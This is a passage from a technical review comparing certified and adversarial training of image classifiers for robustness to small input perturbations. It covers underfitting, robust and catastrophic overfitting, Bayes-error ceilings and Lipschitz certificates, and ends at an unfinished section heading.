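Clean accuracy gives a rough idea of how much of the restriction is needed for robustness. With ordinary training, CNN7 reaches 91.27 percent on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, PGD training lowers this by 2.60 points and IBP training by 23.78. At 8/255, the losses are 12.56 and 42.76 points. If the PGD networks are about as robust as they appear, robustness accounts for about a tenth of IBP's loss at the small radius and at most about three tenths at the large one. At the large radius, PGD training of this architecture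 can probably reach higher accuracy under attack, but with slightly lower clean accuracy.

The case is weaker at 8/255, where MTL-IBP certifies 35.41 percent of the images, slightly below the IBP network's 35.48 percent accuracy under attack. EDAC's 42.48 percent accuracy under attack suggests that CNN7 can represent more robust functions at this radius too, but nobody has certified such a network. If stronger attacks reduced that accuracy to about 35 percent, these networks would provide no evidence that interval training had excluded a more robust function than the one it found.

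## Underfitting in certified training and overfitting in adversarial training

A network from certified training can leave a test image uncertified for two different reasons. Training may have failed to make the network provably robust even on the images it used, which is underfitting. Or training may have succeeded on those images without the result carrying over to new ones, which is overfitting. Telling them apart takes one robust measure, computed in the same way on the training and test images:

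test error = training error + (training accuracy − test accuracy).

A large training error means underfitting, and a large gap between training and test error means overfitting. Suppose a network certifies 60 percent of the test images. If it certifies 62 percent of the training images, underfitting accounts for 38 of the 40 percentage points of test error. If it instead certifies 95 percent of the training images, overfitting accounts for 35 of them. Training and test accuracy must be measured with the same verifier, or with the same attack if the comparison is of accuracy under attack.

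### Robust overfitting

Researchers usually train ordinary image classifiers for as long as they can, because fitting the training set almost perfectly rarely harms test accuracy. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that with adversarial training, longer training can reduce test accuracy under attack. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues with perturbations of up to 8/255, lowering the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Test accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack peaked at 56.8 percent shortly after the first drop in learning rate, then fell to 48.6 percent by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and also found it on other datasets, including SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

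| Dataset and radius | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. TRADES, a newer form of adversarial training, had a reported accuracy of 56.6 percent under attack. Rice and colleagues showed that its accuracy fell to 49.4 percent when they trained to the end, and that plain PGD training reached 57.7 percent on the same architecture if they kept its best checkpoint. Much of the apparent progress since 2017 had come from early stopping. Choosing the checkpoint on the test set would bias the result, so they also tried choosing it on 1,000 held-out training images. On a smaller network this gave 53.1 percent, almost the same as the 53.3 percent of the best checkpoint.

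No other remedy did as well on its own as early stopping. On the smaller network, a penalty on the absolute values of the weights (ℓ1 regularisation) ended at 47.0 percent and a penalty on their squares at 44.8. Hiding random patches of each image gave 51.2 percent. Wider networks peaked higher but still lost accuracy afterwards. Only adding 500,000 extra images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, to early stopping clearly improved on it, reaching 59.8 percent.

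Extra data has since become the main remedy alongside early stopping. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports that 500,000 extra images completely eliminated robust overfitting in its CIFAR-10 experiments. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues trained image generators on the original training set alone, and the generated images provided much of the benefit of real extra data. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of certifiable networks, the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network now uses 300 million generated images and reaches 74 percent accuracy under attack.

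Robust overfitting can't explain why certified accuracy lags, because it lowers the accuracy of adversarially trained networks. It probably accounts for the low score of CTBENCH's PGD network at 8/255, which makes the gap there look smaller than it is. That network trains for another 40 epochs after its learning rate first drops at epoch 200, and Rice and colleagues saw accuracy fall at this stage of training.

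### Signs of both problems in certified training

Certified accuracy on the training images would be the most direct evidence of whether networks trained with interval-based losses underfit. CTBENCH doesn't report it for IBP, SABR or MTL-IBP, because Mao and colleagues ran their verifier only on held-out images. Their tuning gives some indirect evidence, which at first seems to count against underfitting.

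They found that networks trained with hyperparameters from earlier papers often overfit strongly, so they raised the ℓ1 penalty until training and validation performance roughly matched. For methods such as MTL-IBP, whose training provides no good measure for picking a checkpoint, they also averaged the network weights from different points in training. The table shows the ℓ1 penalty coefficients they chose, in millionths.

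| Task | PGD | EDAC | IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 20 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 |

PGD training needed a larger ℓ1 penalty than IBP on every task, which suggests that it overfits more. But the size of the penalty is an imperfect measure of overfitting. PGD's penalty weight at 8/255 is tiny, although that network probably overfitted badly, and Rice and colleagues had already found that ℓ1 regularisation works poorly against robust overfitting.

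Certified training benefited from a penalty on every task except CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the best penalty weight was zero for all six certified methods. So the general claim that certified training underfits is wrong, or at least incomplete.

However, the penalty removed little overfitting from pure IBP. On TinyImageNet, it raised certified accuracy from 19.04 to 19.82 percent and clean accuracy by about a point. On MNIST at 0.3, it raised certified accuracy by 0.26 points. The half-point gain on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is tiny compared with the 44 percent of test images that the IBP network fails to certify. Some overfitting may remain that an ℓ1 penalty can't remove.

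Pure IBP also improves when the training objective becomes less strict, which is typical of underfitting. An overfitted network would not normally do better on new images after such a change. SABR's small boxes and MTL-IBP's small interval weight raise both clean and certified accuracy at a radius of 2/255. Mao and colleagues found that giving the loss on unaltered images 10 to 30 percent of the total weight could also raise both accuracies by a large margin at small radii. SABR's best setting at 2/255 gives this loss 30 percent of the weight, and MTL-IBP's gives it 10 percent.

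Underfitting and overfitting can therefore occur in the same family of methods. At small radii, pure IBP appears mostly to underfit. The mixed losses let the network fit more, which reduces underfitting but leaves more room to overfit. This may be why MTL-IBP needed three times IBP's ℓ1 weight at 2/255 and five times IBP's weight on TinyImageNet. SABR doesn't follow this pattern, since its weight equals IBP's on both tasks.

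The evidence for underfitting is strongest at 8/255, where the interval loss restricts the weights most and even a small ℓ1 penalty does harm. In *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues trained MTL-IBP at this radius on the ordinary CIFAR-10 training set for 260 and for 520 epochs. With half the weight on the interval loss, the longer run raised certified accuracy from 35.08 to 35.95 percent and clean accuracy from 53.69 to 54.68 percent, whereas robust overfitting would have lowered robust accuracy. With an interval weight of only 0.05, longer training lowered certified accuracy from 28.71 to 27.76 percent. Verification did not finish for either run at this lower weight, so the second comparison is only weak evidence that a weaker interval term brings overfitting back.

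### Extra data as a test

Extra training images should help distinguish overfitting from underfitting. They reduce overfitting because a network can't tailor itself to so many individual images, but they shouldn't much improve a network that can't fit the images it already has.

Altstidl and colleagues ran the largest test of this for certified training. They added between 50,000 and 10 million images generated by a diffusion model trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. Each epoch still had 50,000 images, of which 70 percent were generated. Most of their experiments used Lipschitz-bounded networks instead of interval losses. These networks limit how fast the output can change as the input changes, so a large enough lead for the winning class proves that the prediction is robust.

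The table gives certified test accuracy in percent for the longest training runs, except for SortNet with dropout, which did better in a shorter one. Dropout regularises a network by switching off random parts of it during training. ℓ∞-dist Net and SortNet use a radius of 8/255 per pixel. LOT and GloroNet limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation to 36/255, so their scores aren't comparable with the others.

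| Network | No generated images | 1 million | 5 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-dist Net | 34.00 | 37.53 | 37.20 | 37.03 |
| SortNet, dropout | 39.72 | 41.23 | 40.35 | 41.32 |
| SortNet, no dropout | 36.50 | 41.76 | 41.52 | 41.78 |
| LOT, large | 64.39 | 68.93 | 69.05 | 69.03 |
| GloroNet, large | 65.21 | 68.05 | 68.12 | 68.11 |

Every network gained between 1.6 and 5.3 points, so all of them seem to have overfitted to some degree. The gains tended to be larger where generated images had closed a larger gap between training and test accuracy. For example, removing dropout from SortNet made it worse with real images alone, but slightly better with enough generated images.

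Beyond a million images, the gains nearly stop for both small and large networks. By then the gap between training and test accuracy has mostly closed, but SortNet still misclassifies about 45 percent of unaltered test images. It must therefore misclassify many training images too, which means it is underfitting.

SortNet's clean training accuracy gives a rough lower limit on how much it underfitted before the extra data. With dropout and 3,000 epochs on real images, its clean test accuracy was 53.38 percent, and its clean training accuracy was 4.16 points higher, or about 57.5 percent. Certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so the network failed to certify at least 42.5 percent of its training images. It failed to certify 60.3 percent of test images, so underfitting accounts for at least 42.5 of those 60.3 points, or about 70 percent. Without dropout, the same calculation gives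 at least 31 of 62.6 points.

*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2024) also observes that the leading Lipschitz-based methods tend to underfit. It argues that generated images help because they are easier to classify on average. Mixing them in lowers the share of hard images, so training can focus on a robust decision boundary. If this is right, generated data can help an underfitted network too, and some of the gains in the table may not come from reducing overfitting.

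Adversarial training keeps improving with more generated data after certified training has leveled off. Altstidl and colleagues cite gains of 2.65 and 2.52 points for two of Gowal and colleagues' networks when the number of generated images rose from 1 million to 100 million. They infer that certified robustness is harder to scale, since after a certain point only better algorithms and larger networks can help. Their own experiments stopped at 10 million images, so the comparison isn't quite even, but their curves are so flat between 1 and 10 million that a later rise seems unlikely.

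Certified networks also lost little accuracy from training too long. Their certified accuracy always differed by less than half a percentage point between the best and last epochs, whereas accuracy under attack differed by 8.2 points in the CIFAR-10 experiment of Rice and colleagues.

*Lipschitz Thinking* reports a larger benefit from more data, citing a measurement by Prach and Lampert in which every doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 percent certified accuracy. At that rate, adding a million images to the original 50,000, which is more than four doublings, would add about 22 points. Altstidl and colleagues saw a gain of no more than 5.3 points. One possible reason is that images from a generator trained on the same 50,000 photographs contain less new information than real ones.

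### The failure of MTL-IBP with generated data

This evidence leaves the question open for interval losses. When Altstidl and colleagues added generated images to MTL-IBP training at 8/255, certified accuracy fell from about 35 percent to zero, while clean accuracy rose to 95 percent. They conclude that the method can't benefit from generated images.

Underfitting would have limited the network's gain from the extra images, but it should not have removed all its robustness. Overfitting does not explain the result either, because the network generalised very well, with 95 percent clean accuracy on test images compared with the 91.27 percent CNN7 reaches with ordinary training.

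The table compares runs of 260 epochs with runs of 520 epochs that had twice as many generated images. Each pair of figures gives clean and certified accuracy in percent. (The published caption appears to have the two the wrong way round, since certified accuracy can't be the higher one.)

| Images, 260 epochs | Clean / certified | Images, 520 epochs | Clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55.46 / 34.14 | 100,000 | 55.88 / 34.57 |
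| 100,000 | 57.70 / 32.04 | 200,000 | 57.34 / 33.05 |
| 500,000 | 79.31 / 0.34 | 1 million | 79.10 / 0.54 |
| 5 million | 94.60 / 0.00 | 10 million | 95.09 / 0.00 |

The figures in the third row are preliminary because verification didn't finish within 24 hours. Even so, the two runs in each row are very similar. Doubling the length of training almost exactly made up for doubling the data.

A fault in the training schedule could produce this pattern. MTL-IBP training raises the radius gradually from zero. If the program measured that warm-up in passes over the enlarged dataset, while each epoch still contained only 50,000 images, training would end before the radius reached 8/255. With millions of images, the radius would hardly have left zero, and the network would be accurate but have almost no defence. This is a guess, since Altstidl and colleagues don't report the radius their runs reached.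 It would be easy to check, and until someone does, the collapse is poor evidence about whether interval-trained networks lack data.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Interval losses have also proved useful for a problem in adversarial training that has a similar name to robust overfitting but a different cause. PGD takes several steps for every training image, which makes training slow. The cheaper fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, takes a single step to a corner of the ball:

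x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(f(x), y)).

Catastrophic overfitting occurs when a network trained against a single-step attack suddenly loses almost all its accuracy under PGD while still resisting the single-step attack. It differs from robust overfitting, in which robustness fails to generalize from training images to test images under the same attack, because the failure is in generalizing from a weak attack to a stronger one.

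A one-dimensional example shows how a single-step attack can miss an adversarial input. Suppose the correct class leads by |4t − 2| − 1, where t is the change to the input and lies in [−1, 1]. At t = 0 the lead is 1, and it shrinks as t starts to increase. FGSM therefore steps to t = 1, where the lead is 1 again, and finds no error. PGD with steps of 0.25 reaches t = 0.5 after two steps, where the lead is −1 and the network misclassifies the input. A network can lower its training loss by developing dips like this one between the starting point and the corner.

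Interval bounds always include the dip. If the network computes the lead as ReLU(4t − 2) + ReLU(2 − 4t) − 1, interval arithmetic gives the lead a lower bound of −1, and an interval loss penalises the network based on that bound. Pure IBP is immune to catastrophic overfitting because it doesn't use an attack.

De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, tested whether adding such a loss to single-step training would prevent the failure. Unlike most work on certified training, theirs chose the settings for accuracy under attack instead of certified accuracy. They used MTL-IBP and two other methods. Exp-IBP multiplies the two losses instead of adding them:

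L_Exp = L_adv^(1 − α) · L_IBP^α.

ForwAbs adds a penalty to the adversarial loss that needs less computation. It propagates the radius of the input box through the absolute values of all the weights, as if every ReLU left its input unchanged, and penalises the output radius. This takes one pass through the network.

On CIFAR-10, they trained a deep residual network, PreActResNet18, for 30 epochs. With FGSM alone, its accuracy under PGD collapsed about halfway through training at 8/255 and by the third epoch at 24/255. All three methods prevented the collapse at both radii. The methods also worked with N-FGSM, which adds random noise before the step and is less prone to collapse but, on its own, still fails at 20/255 and above. At 24/255, all three scored higher than training with five-step PGD and took less time.

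This may help explain a finding in CTBENCH. On every task except CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Mao and colleagues got the best certified accuracy from MTL-IBP with a one-step attack, and more steps lowered it. The interval term may keep the network smooth enough for one step to be adequate.

### Interval losses as regularisers

De Palma and colleagues also trained CNN7 for 160 epochs, a schedule from the certified training literature. The table shows percent accuracy under AutoAttack, averaged over five runs. PGD-5 and PGD-10 are adversarial training with five and ten PGD steps, and Exp-IBP and ForwAbs use N-FGSM as their attack.

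| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76 | 7.13 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| PGD-5 | 37.32 | 18.19 | 11.47 | 5.52 |
| PGD-10 | 40.14 | 21.13 | 15.14 | 6.15 |
| ForwAbs | 37.92 | 17.61 | 14.39 | 4.31 |
| Exp-IBP | 38.44 | 20.72 | 14.79 | 3.25 |
| Pure IBP | 29.43 | 21.72 | 16.73 | 3.78 |

On CIFAR-10, the most useful amount of interval regularisation depends on the radius. At 8/255, pure IBP is almost 11 points behind PGD-10, which fits the signs of underfitting at that radius. Exp-IBP does much better there, with an interval term too light for interval bounds to certify any of its test images. At 24/255, pure IBP is the best method in the table. The usual gap is reversed for this architecture and schedule, since interval bounds alone certify 16.56 percent of the test images for the IBP network, more than the PGD-10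 network's accuracy under attack.

However, the reversal happens at very low accuracy. A classifier that gives the same answer for every image would have 10 percent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the best network is less than seven points better than one that ignores its input. De Palma and colleagues also note that choosing settings for attacked accuracy at such large radii considerably lowers clean accuracy. PGD-10 may also not be the best that adversarial training can do, since going from five steps to ten added 3.67 points at 24/255.

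Bound-based losses do more than keep the weights small. De Palma and colleagues tried a strong ℓ1 penalty on PreActResNet18, and it tightened the interval bounds much less than ForwAbs did. Adversarial training also tightens the bounds slightly. Networks trained with more attack steps had lower interval losses, even though their training did not optimize for this. Some tightening of the bounds therefore seems to accompany robustness, and the harm comes from forcing too much of it.

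The point at which interval regularization becomes too strong also depends on the data. On CIFAR-100, no interval method matched PGD-5, and pure IBP scored 3.78 percent, compared with 6.15 percent for PGD-10. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of classes. On SVHN with PreActResNet18, N-FGSM showed no catastrophic overfitting at any radius they tried, but adding MTL-IBP's interval term appeared to cause it at 12/255. They attribute this to the loss being extremely sensitive in deep networks, where the interval bounds are enormous at the start of training. A small α gives the interval term almost no influence, while a larger one makes training unstable.

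## How the perturbation set and the data change the gap

Nearly all the comparisons so far limit the change to each pixel, and they use the same few datasets. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, by De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), also varied the shape of the perturbation set and the distance between classes. It covers only older certified methods, not SABR or mixed losses such as MTL-IBP.

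### Per-pixel and Euclidean limits

De Bartolomeis and colleagues compared adversarial training with four certified training methods: IBP, a faster variant called Fast IBP, CROWN-IBP, and COAP, which uses the tightest bounds of the four, from the DeepZ relaxation. They tested every network with the strongest version of AutoAttack, so all the scores measure accuracy under attack and aren't affected by failed proofs.

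A Euclidean limit caps the length of the whole perturbation. At a radius of 36/255, an attacker can change one pixel value by 36 brightness steps or all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.65 steps each. The table gives accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, in percent.

| Limit and radius | Adversarial | COAP | Best certified method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per pixel, 2/255 | 62.2 | 57.3 | 57.3 (COAP) |
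| Per pixel, 4/255 | 49.4 | 39.1 | 41.5 (Fast IBP) |
| Per pixel, 8/255 | 30.2 | 22.5 | 32.7 (CROWN-IBP) |
| Euclidean, 9/255 | 78.3 | 76.7 | 76.7 (COAP) |
| Euclidean, 18/255 | 75.4 | 68.4 | 68.4 (COAP) |
| Euclidean, 36/255 | 70.2 | 55.3 | 55.3 (COAP) |
| Euclidean, 72/255 | 61.4 | 37.0 | 37.0 (COAP) |

The paper's main text reports CIFAR-10 gaps of up to 25 points in clean accuracy and 15 points in accuracy under attack for both perturbation limits. Its detailed results show gaps that large only for the Euclidean limit of 36/255. For the per-pixel limit of 2/255, the gaps are about 17 and 5 points. On TinyImageNet, the gaps reach 35 and 20 points.

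MNIST with a per-pixel limit is the exception to the usual result that adversarial training is more accurate under attack than certified training. Fast IBP beat adversarial training there at every radius, with accuracy under attack of 98.3 percent versus 97.9 percent at a radius of 0.1, and 89.6 percent versus 67.9 percent at 0.4. With a Euclidean limit, COAP trailed adversarial training by 6.5 points at a radius of 0.75 and by 21.0 points at 1.25.

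Under Euclidean limits, the tightest relaxation also gave the best certified networks, the reverse of the paradox of certified training. One likely reason is that intervals fit a box-shaped perturbation set better than a Euclidean ball. If the joint change in x and y has a Euclidean length of at most ε, then x + y can change by at most about 1.41ε. Interval arithmetic gives a bound of 2ε, and for a sum of n such terms it overestimates the change by a factor of √n. At a limit of 72/255, the CROWN-IBP and Fast IBP networks misclassified 90 percent of the unaltered images, no better than always predicting the same class.

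### Radius, alignment and margin

De Bartolomeis and colleagues then looked for what widens the gap, using COAP to represent certified training. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and on an artificial task with two concentric spheres in ten dimensions, one for each class. The network for the spheres had one hidden layer of 100 neurons and was trained on 500 points. In the standard setup, the spheres are 20 apart and the attacker can move a point by 5, so a classifier with its boundary halfway between them is perfectly robust. Any errors therefore come from the network, the training or the small sample.

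The gap widened steadily with the Euclidean radius on both tasks. On CIFAR-10, COAP's shortfall under attack grew from 1.6 points at 9/255 to 24.4 at 72/255. But not every certified training method falls further behind as the perturbations grow. On MNIST with a per-pixel limit, COAP went from 0.5 points behind adversarial training at a limit of 0.1 to 48.5 points behind at 0.4, while Fast IBP's lead grew from 0.4 to 21.7 points.

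The gap also depends on alignment, which measures how closely the attacker can follow the shortest path to the decision boundary of the best robust classifier. It is the largest cosine between that path and any permitted perturbation, averaged over the data. To vary alignment, De Bartolomeis and colleagues drew k random directions at right angles to each other and let the attacker move up to ε along any one of them. A larger k makes it more likely that one direction points towards the boundary. With the largest k, the gap on the spheres reached 25 points in clean accuracy and 45 points under attack. On CIFAR-10, it reached 15 points in clean accuracy and 5 under attack.

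Raising k improves alignment, but it also makes COAP's bound cover more perturbations that the attacker can't use. The bound treats the effect of the input as linear, and a linear function has the same maximum on a set as on its convex hull. It therefore has to cover every mixture of the k directions, while the real attacker can use only one direction at a time. These extra mixtures would widen the gap even if alignment didn't matter. Alignment also can't explain why the gap on CIFAR-10 is larger for Euclidean limits than for per-pixel limits, because both balls contain small steps in every direction and so have an alignment of exactly 1.

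The last factor is the margin, the smallest distance between two points of different classes. On the spheres, with a perturbation radius of 4, shrinking the margin widened the gap to 30 points in clean accuracy and 35 under attack. There is no corresponding experiment on photographs, whose margin can't be adjusted.

Measured distances are further evidence that closeness between classes doesn't explain why the gap is larger on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that the closest training images with different labels were 0.737 apart on MNIST and 0.212 apart on CIFAR-10 under the per-pixel measure. Two balls of radius 0.3, one around each image, cover 81 percent of the MNIST distance, while two balls of radius 8/255 cover only 30 percent of the CIFAR-10 distance.

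### Unstable neurons as a common cause

De Bartolomeis and colleagues propose that all three factors act through unstable neurons. A large radius or a small margin leaves less room for the decision boundary, so the network needs more linear pieces to fit it between the classes. More of the kinks between those pieces then fall inside the perturbation balls, where they make neurons unstable. Relaxations are loose mainly at unstable neurons, and a looser relaxation regularises the network too strongly. An earlier workshop paper, *Certified Defences Hurt Generalisation* (De Bartolomeis et al., 2022), had already identified the large number of relaxed constraints as a cause, together with alignment.

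To test this, they summed the share of unstable neurons over all training epochs. The total rose as alignment and radius increased on both tasks, and as the margin shrank on the spheres. They acknowledge that nobody can change the number of unstable neurons while holding everything else fixed, so the evidence is correlational.

Part of that correlation would appear whatever the cause of the gap. In a network with one hidden layer and fixed weights, a larger perturbation set can only widen the range of each neuron's input, so it never makes an unstable neuron stable. The counts of unstable neurons for radius and alignment would therefore tend to rise even if instability did not widen the gap. The margin experiment avoids this problem because it keeps the perturbation set fixed, but it covers only the artificial task.

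Comparisons between training methods show the opposite pattern. In CTBENCH at 2/255, the MTL-IBP network has more unstable neurons than the pure IBP network, but its accuracy under attack is much closer to that of an adversarially trained network. A low count can mean that the loss has forced the network to learn a simpler, less accurate function. The number of unstable neurons may help explain why a given method does worse on a harder task, but it is a poor predictor of which method has the larger gap.

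### Which findings hold for newer methods

CTBENCH allows a partial check. For each study, the table gives the best adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack minus the best certified network's, in percentage points. A negative number means the certified network did better.

| Task, per-pixel limit | Older methods (2023) | CTBENCH |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.39 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | −3.7 | 0.36 |
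| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 4.9 | 4.73 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | −2.5 | 6.37 |

All three exceptions disappear, mainly because the adversarial baselines are better. At 8/255, the best accuracy under attack rose by about 12 points for adversarial training, from 30.2 to 42.48 percent, but by only about 3 points for certified training. The two studies used different architectures, which accounts for some of this. Robust overfitting probably contributed too, since the 2023 network trained for another 70 epochs after its learning rate first dropped.

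At 2/255 the shortfall is almost unchanged, although both networks are about ten points more accurate under attack. On TinyImageNet the shortfall fell from as much as 20 points to 4.67. MTL-IBP's clean accuracy is still 10 to 24 points below that of PGD training on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

The findings on Euclidean limits, alignment and margin remain untested for mixed losses, because Mao and colleagues considered only per-pixel limits.

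### A ceiling set by the data

Some robust accuracy may be out of reach for any classifier. A photograph of a dog's back can look just like a cat, and if identical images sometimes show one and sometimes the other, every classifier will get some of them wrong. The lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve is called the Bayes error:

β = average over inputs x of (1 − probability of the most likely class at x).

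Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, argue that requiring robustness raises the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier can achieve. A robust classifier must give every point in the ball around an input the same label as the input, which they model by spreading each input's label evenly over its ball. This convolves each class's distribution with the ball, and the resulting blur either increases the overlap between classes or leaves it unchanged. On two artificial datasets at a radius of 0.15, the Bayes error rose from 8.54 to 9.24 percent and from 5.39 to 9.66 percent.

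The ceiling calculation assigns each point its most likely class after blurring. It counts all blurred data within ε of a different class as lost, and elsewhere counts only the remaining label errors. The ceiling is 100 percent minus these two losses.

Suppose one class is spread evenly over [−1, 0], the other over [0, 1], and ε is 0.2. The classes don't overlap, so the Bayes error is zero. Blurring raises it to 5 percent, and the ceiling on robust accuracy is 80 percent. A classifier that switches at 0 reaches this ceiling because it is not robust only on the fifth of inputs that lie within 0.2 of 0, and no other classifier does better.

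For CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 2/255 per pixel, Zhang and Sun calculate a ceiling of 67.49 percent on certified accuracy. The best result they cite is 62.84 percent, and they present the ceiling as a reason for slow progress.

Even a correct ceiling on true robust accuracy could not explain why two training methods differ, because it depends on the data and the radius and applies to every classifier. IBP and MTL-IBP face the same ceiling, yet their certified accuracies are more than eight points apart. A ceiling could show that the measured gap is too large. CTBENCH's PGD network scores 72.41 percent under attack. If no classifier can exceed 67.49 percent on these images, at least 4.92 points of that score come from vulnerable images that AutoAttack failed to break. The gap to MTL-IBP's 64.41 percent certified accuracy would then shrink from 8.00 points to at most 3.08, and the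 ceiling would not explain the rest.

The 67.49 percent figure is itself doubtful, because the formula as printed in effect applies the perturbation twice. This can give too low a ceiling when there is empty space between the classes. Suppose the data consist of two equally likely points, at 0 and 1, with different labels and a radius of 0.4. A classifier that switches at 0.5 labels every point in both balls correctly, so its robust accuracy is 100 percent. Blurring spreads the points over [−0.4, 0.4] and [0.6, 1.4]. The formula then adds another step of 0.4 from the blurred positions, which puts a quarter of the data within reach of the other class and gives a ceiling of 75 percent.

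The ceiling also depends on an estimate of how images are distributed. Zhang and Sun use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every sample image and adds up the bumps for each class. In 3,072 dimensions, even 50,000 images are very sparse. Wider bumps make the classes overlap more, so the ceiling depends on the chosen width as well as on the images.

Their own analysis shows that the Bayes error is zero if no input occurs with two labels. They reply that photographs lose information, and that a relabelling project gave more than a third of CIFAR-10 images uncertain labels. But the benchmark scores each image against one fixed label, and disagreement between annotators doesn't stop a classifier from matching that label.

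Further proofs could refute the 67.49 percent ceiling for the CIFAR-10 test set. The ordinary CNN7 in the 2026 verification benchmark already has 66.04 percent certified accuracy. Verification timed out on another 658 images, and proving robustness for 146 of them would raise certified accuracy above the ceiling.

A follow-up, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), relaxes the requirement so that a classifier only has to be right for most perturbations in the ball. The Bayes error still limits accuracy, but the limit corresponds to the one for full robustness on a much smaller ball.

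### Robust classifiers that exist but are hard to learn

The distances between real images suggest a much higher ceiling. Yang and colleagues found that every CIFAR-10 test image was at least 0.220 from any training image of another class, about seven times the radius of 8/255. They proved that if the classes are at least 2r apart, choosing the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust up to radius r. For the CIFAR-10 training set, r is 0.106, or about 27/255. These figures cover only the images in the dataset, and rarer photographs from different classes could be closer together.

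*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) directly computes the lowest possible robust error on a set of images. Each image is surrounded by a ball of allowed perturbations, and the method links images of different classes whose balls overlap. At a point in both balls, the probabilities that a randomized classifier gives the two correct labels sum to at most 1, so its worst-case probabilities of classifying the two images correctly also sum to at most 1. Larger overlapping groups add similar limits, and linear programming finds the highest total probability that satisfies them all. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) had solved the two-class version.

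With a Euclidean limit of 1.0 on CIFAR-10, the lowest possible error on the training images was zero, while the best certified network on a public leaderboard had an error of 60 percent. On MNIST at 1.52, the figures were zero and 27 percent. With TRADES, an adversarial training method, error on three CIFAR-10 classes did not fall much below 60 percent at a radius where almost no error was unavoidable. Overlap between the perturbation balls around images of different classes therefore explains very little of the error from either kind of training on these images.

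Even when a robust classifier exists, it can be impossible to learn from the available data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for any dataset size, there is a family of tasks where each task has a perfectly robust classifier and ordinary accuracy is easy to learn, but every learning algorithm averages less than 51 percent robust accuracy across the family. This limit also applies to both adversarial and certified training. Because it is an average over many tasks, the two methods can still differ on any particular task, such as CIFAR-10.

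## Whether other kinds of certificate escape the gap

If loose convex relaxations were the only cause of the gap, certificates that don't use them should close it. Two such kinds are Lipschitz certificates, which bound how fast a network's output can change, and randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of the input. De Palma notes that both work best against perturbations of limited Euclidean length.

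### The margin and the Lipschitz constant

A function is L-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance r never moves its output by more than Lr. Suppose this holds for a network's logits under the per-pixel measure, and the winning class leads the runner-up by a margin M. A perturbation of size ε can lower the leading logit by at most Lε and raise any other by at most Lε, so the answer can't change as long as 2Lε is below M:

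per-pixel radius = M / (2L).

Under the Euclidean measure, the whole vector of logits moves by a length of at most Lε, which changes the difference between two logits by at most √2·Lε:

Euclidean radius = M / (√2·L).

Once the Lipschitz constant L is known, one pass through the network gives the certificate. But finding the exact L is NP-hard, so in practice researchers multiply the constants of the separate layers. On ordinary networks the product is too large to be useful. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, used gradient ascent to estimate how fast the output of ResNet-110, a standard image classifier, changes near its inputs. Their estimate was 235, while the product was 23.4 billion. For LiResNet, a network designed to keep the product small, the estimate was 22 and the product was 37.

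The product of the layer constants can be loose for the same reason as interval bounds. For example, in the two-layer network with hidden values x + y and x − y and output 2x, each layer has a constant of 2 under the per-pixel measure, so the product is 4, twice the true value. Under the Euclidean measure each layer has a constant of √2, so the product is 2, the true value. The first layer stretches every direction equally, and many Euclidean Lipschitz networks get the same effect by using orthogonal matrices, which preserve length.

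Even the exact constant can understate robustness, because it describes the steepest place anywhere in the input space. Suppose the right class leads by

1 − 10·ReLU(x − 2).

The lead is 1 from x = 0 to x = 2, then falls to zero at x = 2.1. Its steepest slope is 10, so the certified radius at x = 0 is 1/10 = 0.1, although the nearest error is 2.1 away.

The score 2.1 − x gives the same answer at every input, but its slope is only 1, so it certifies the full 2.1. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes the general version, in which the score is the signed distance to the decision boundary. For two classes, this score is always 1-Lipschitz and its certificates are exact. In principle, every two-class classifier therefore has a counterpart that gives the same answers with no gap between certified and actual robustness. The difficulty is building a network that can represent this score and training it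 to do so.

### Networks that cannot compute OR

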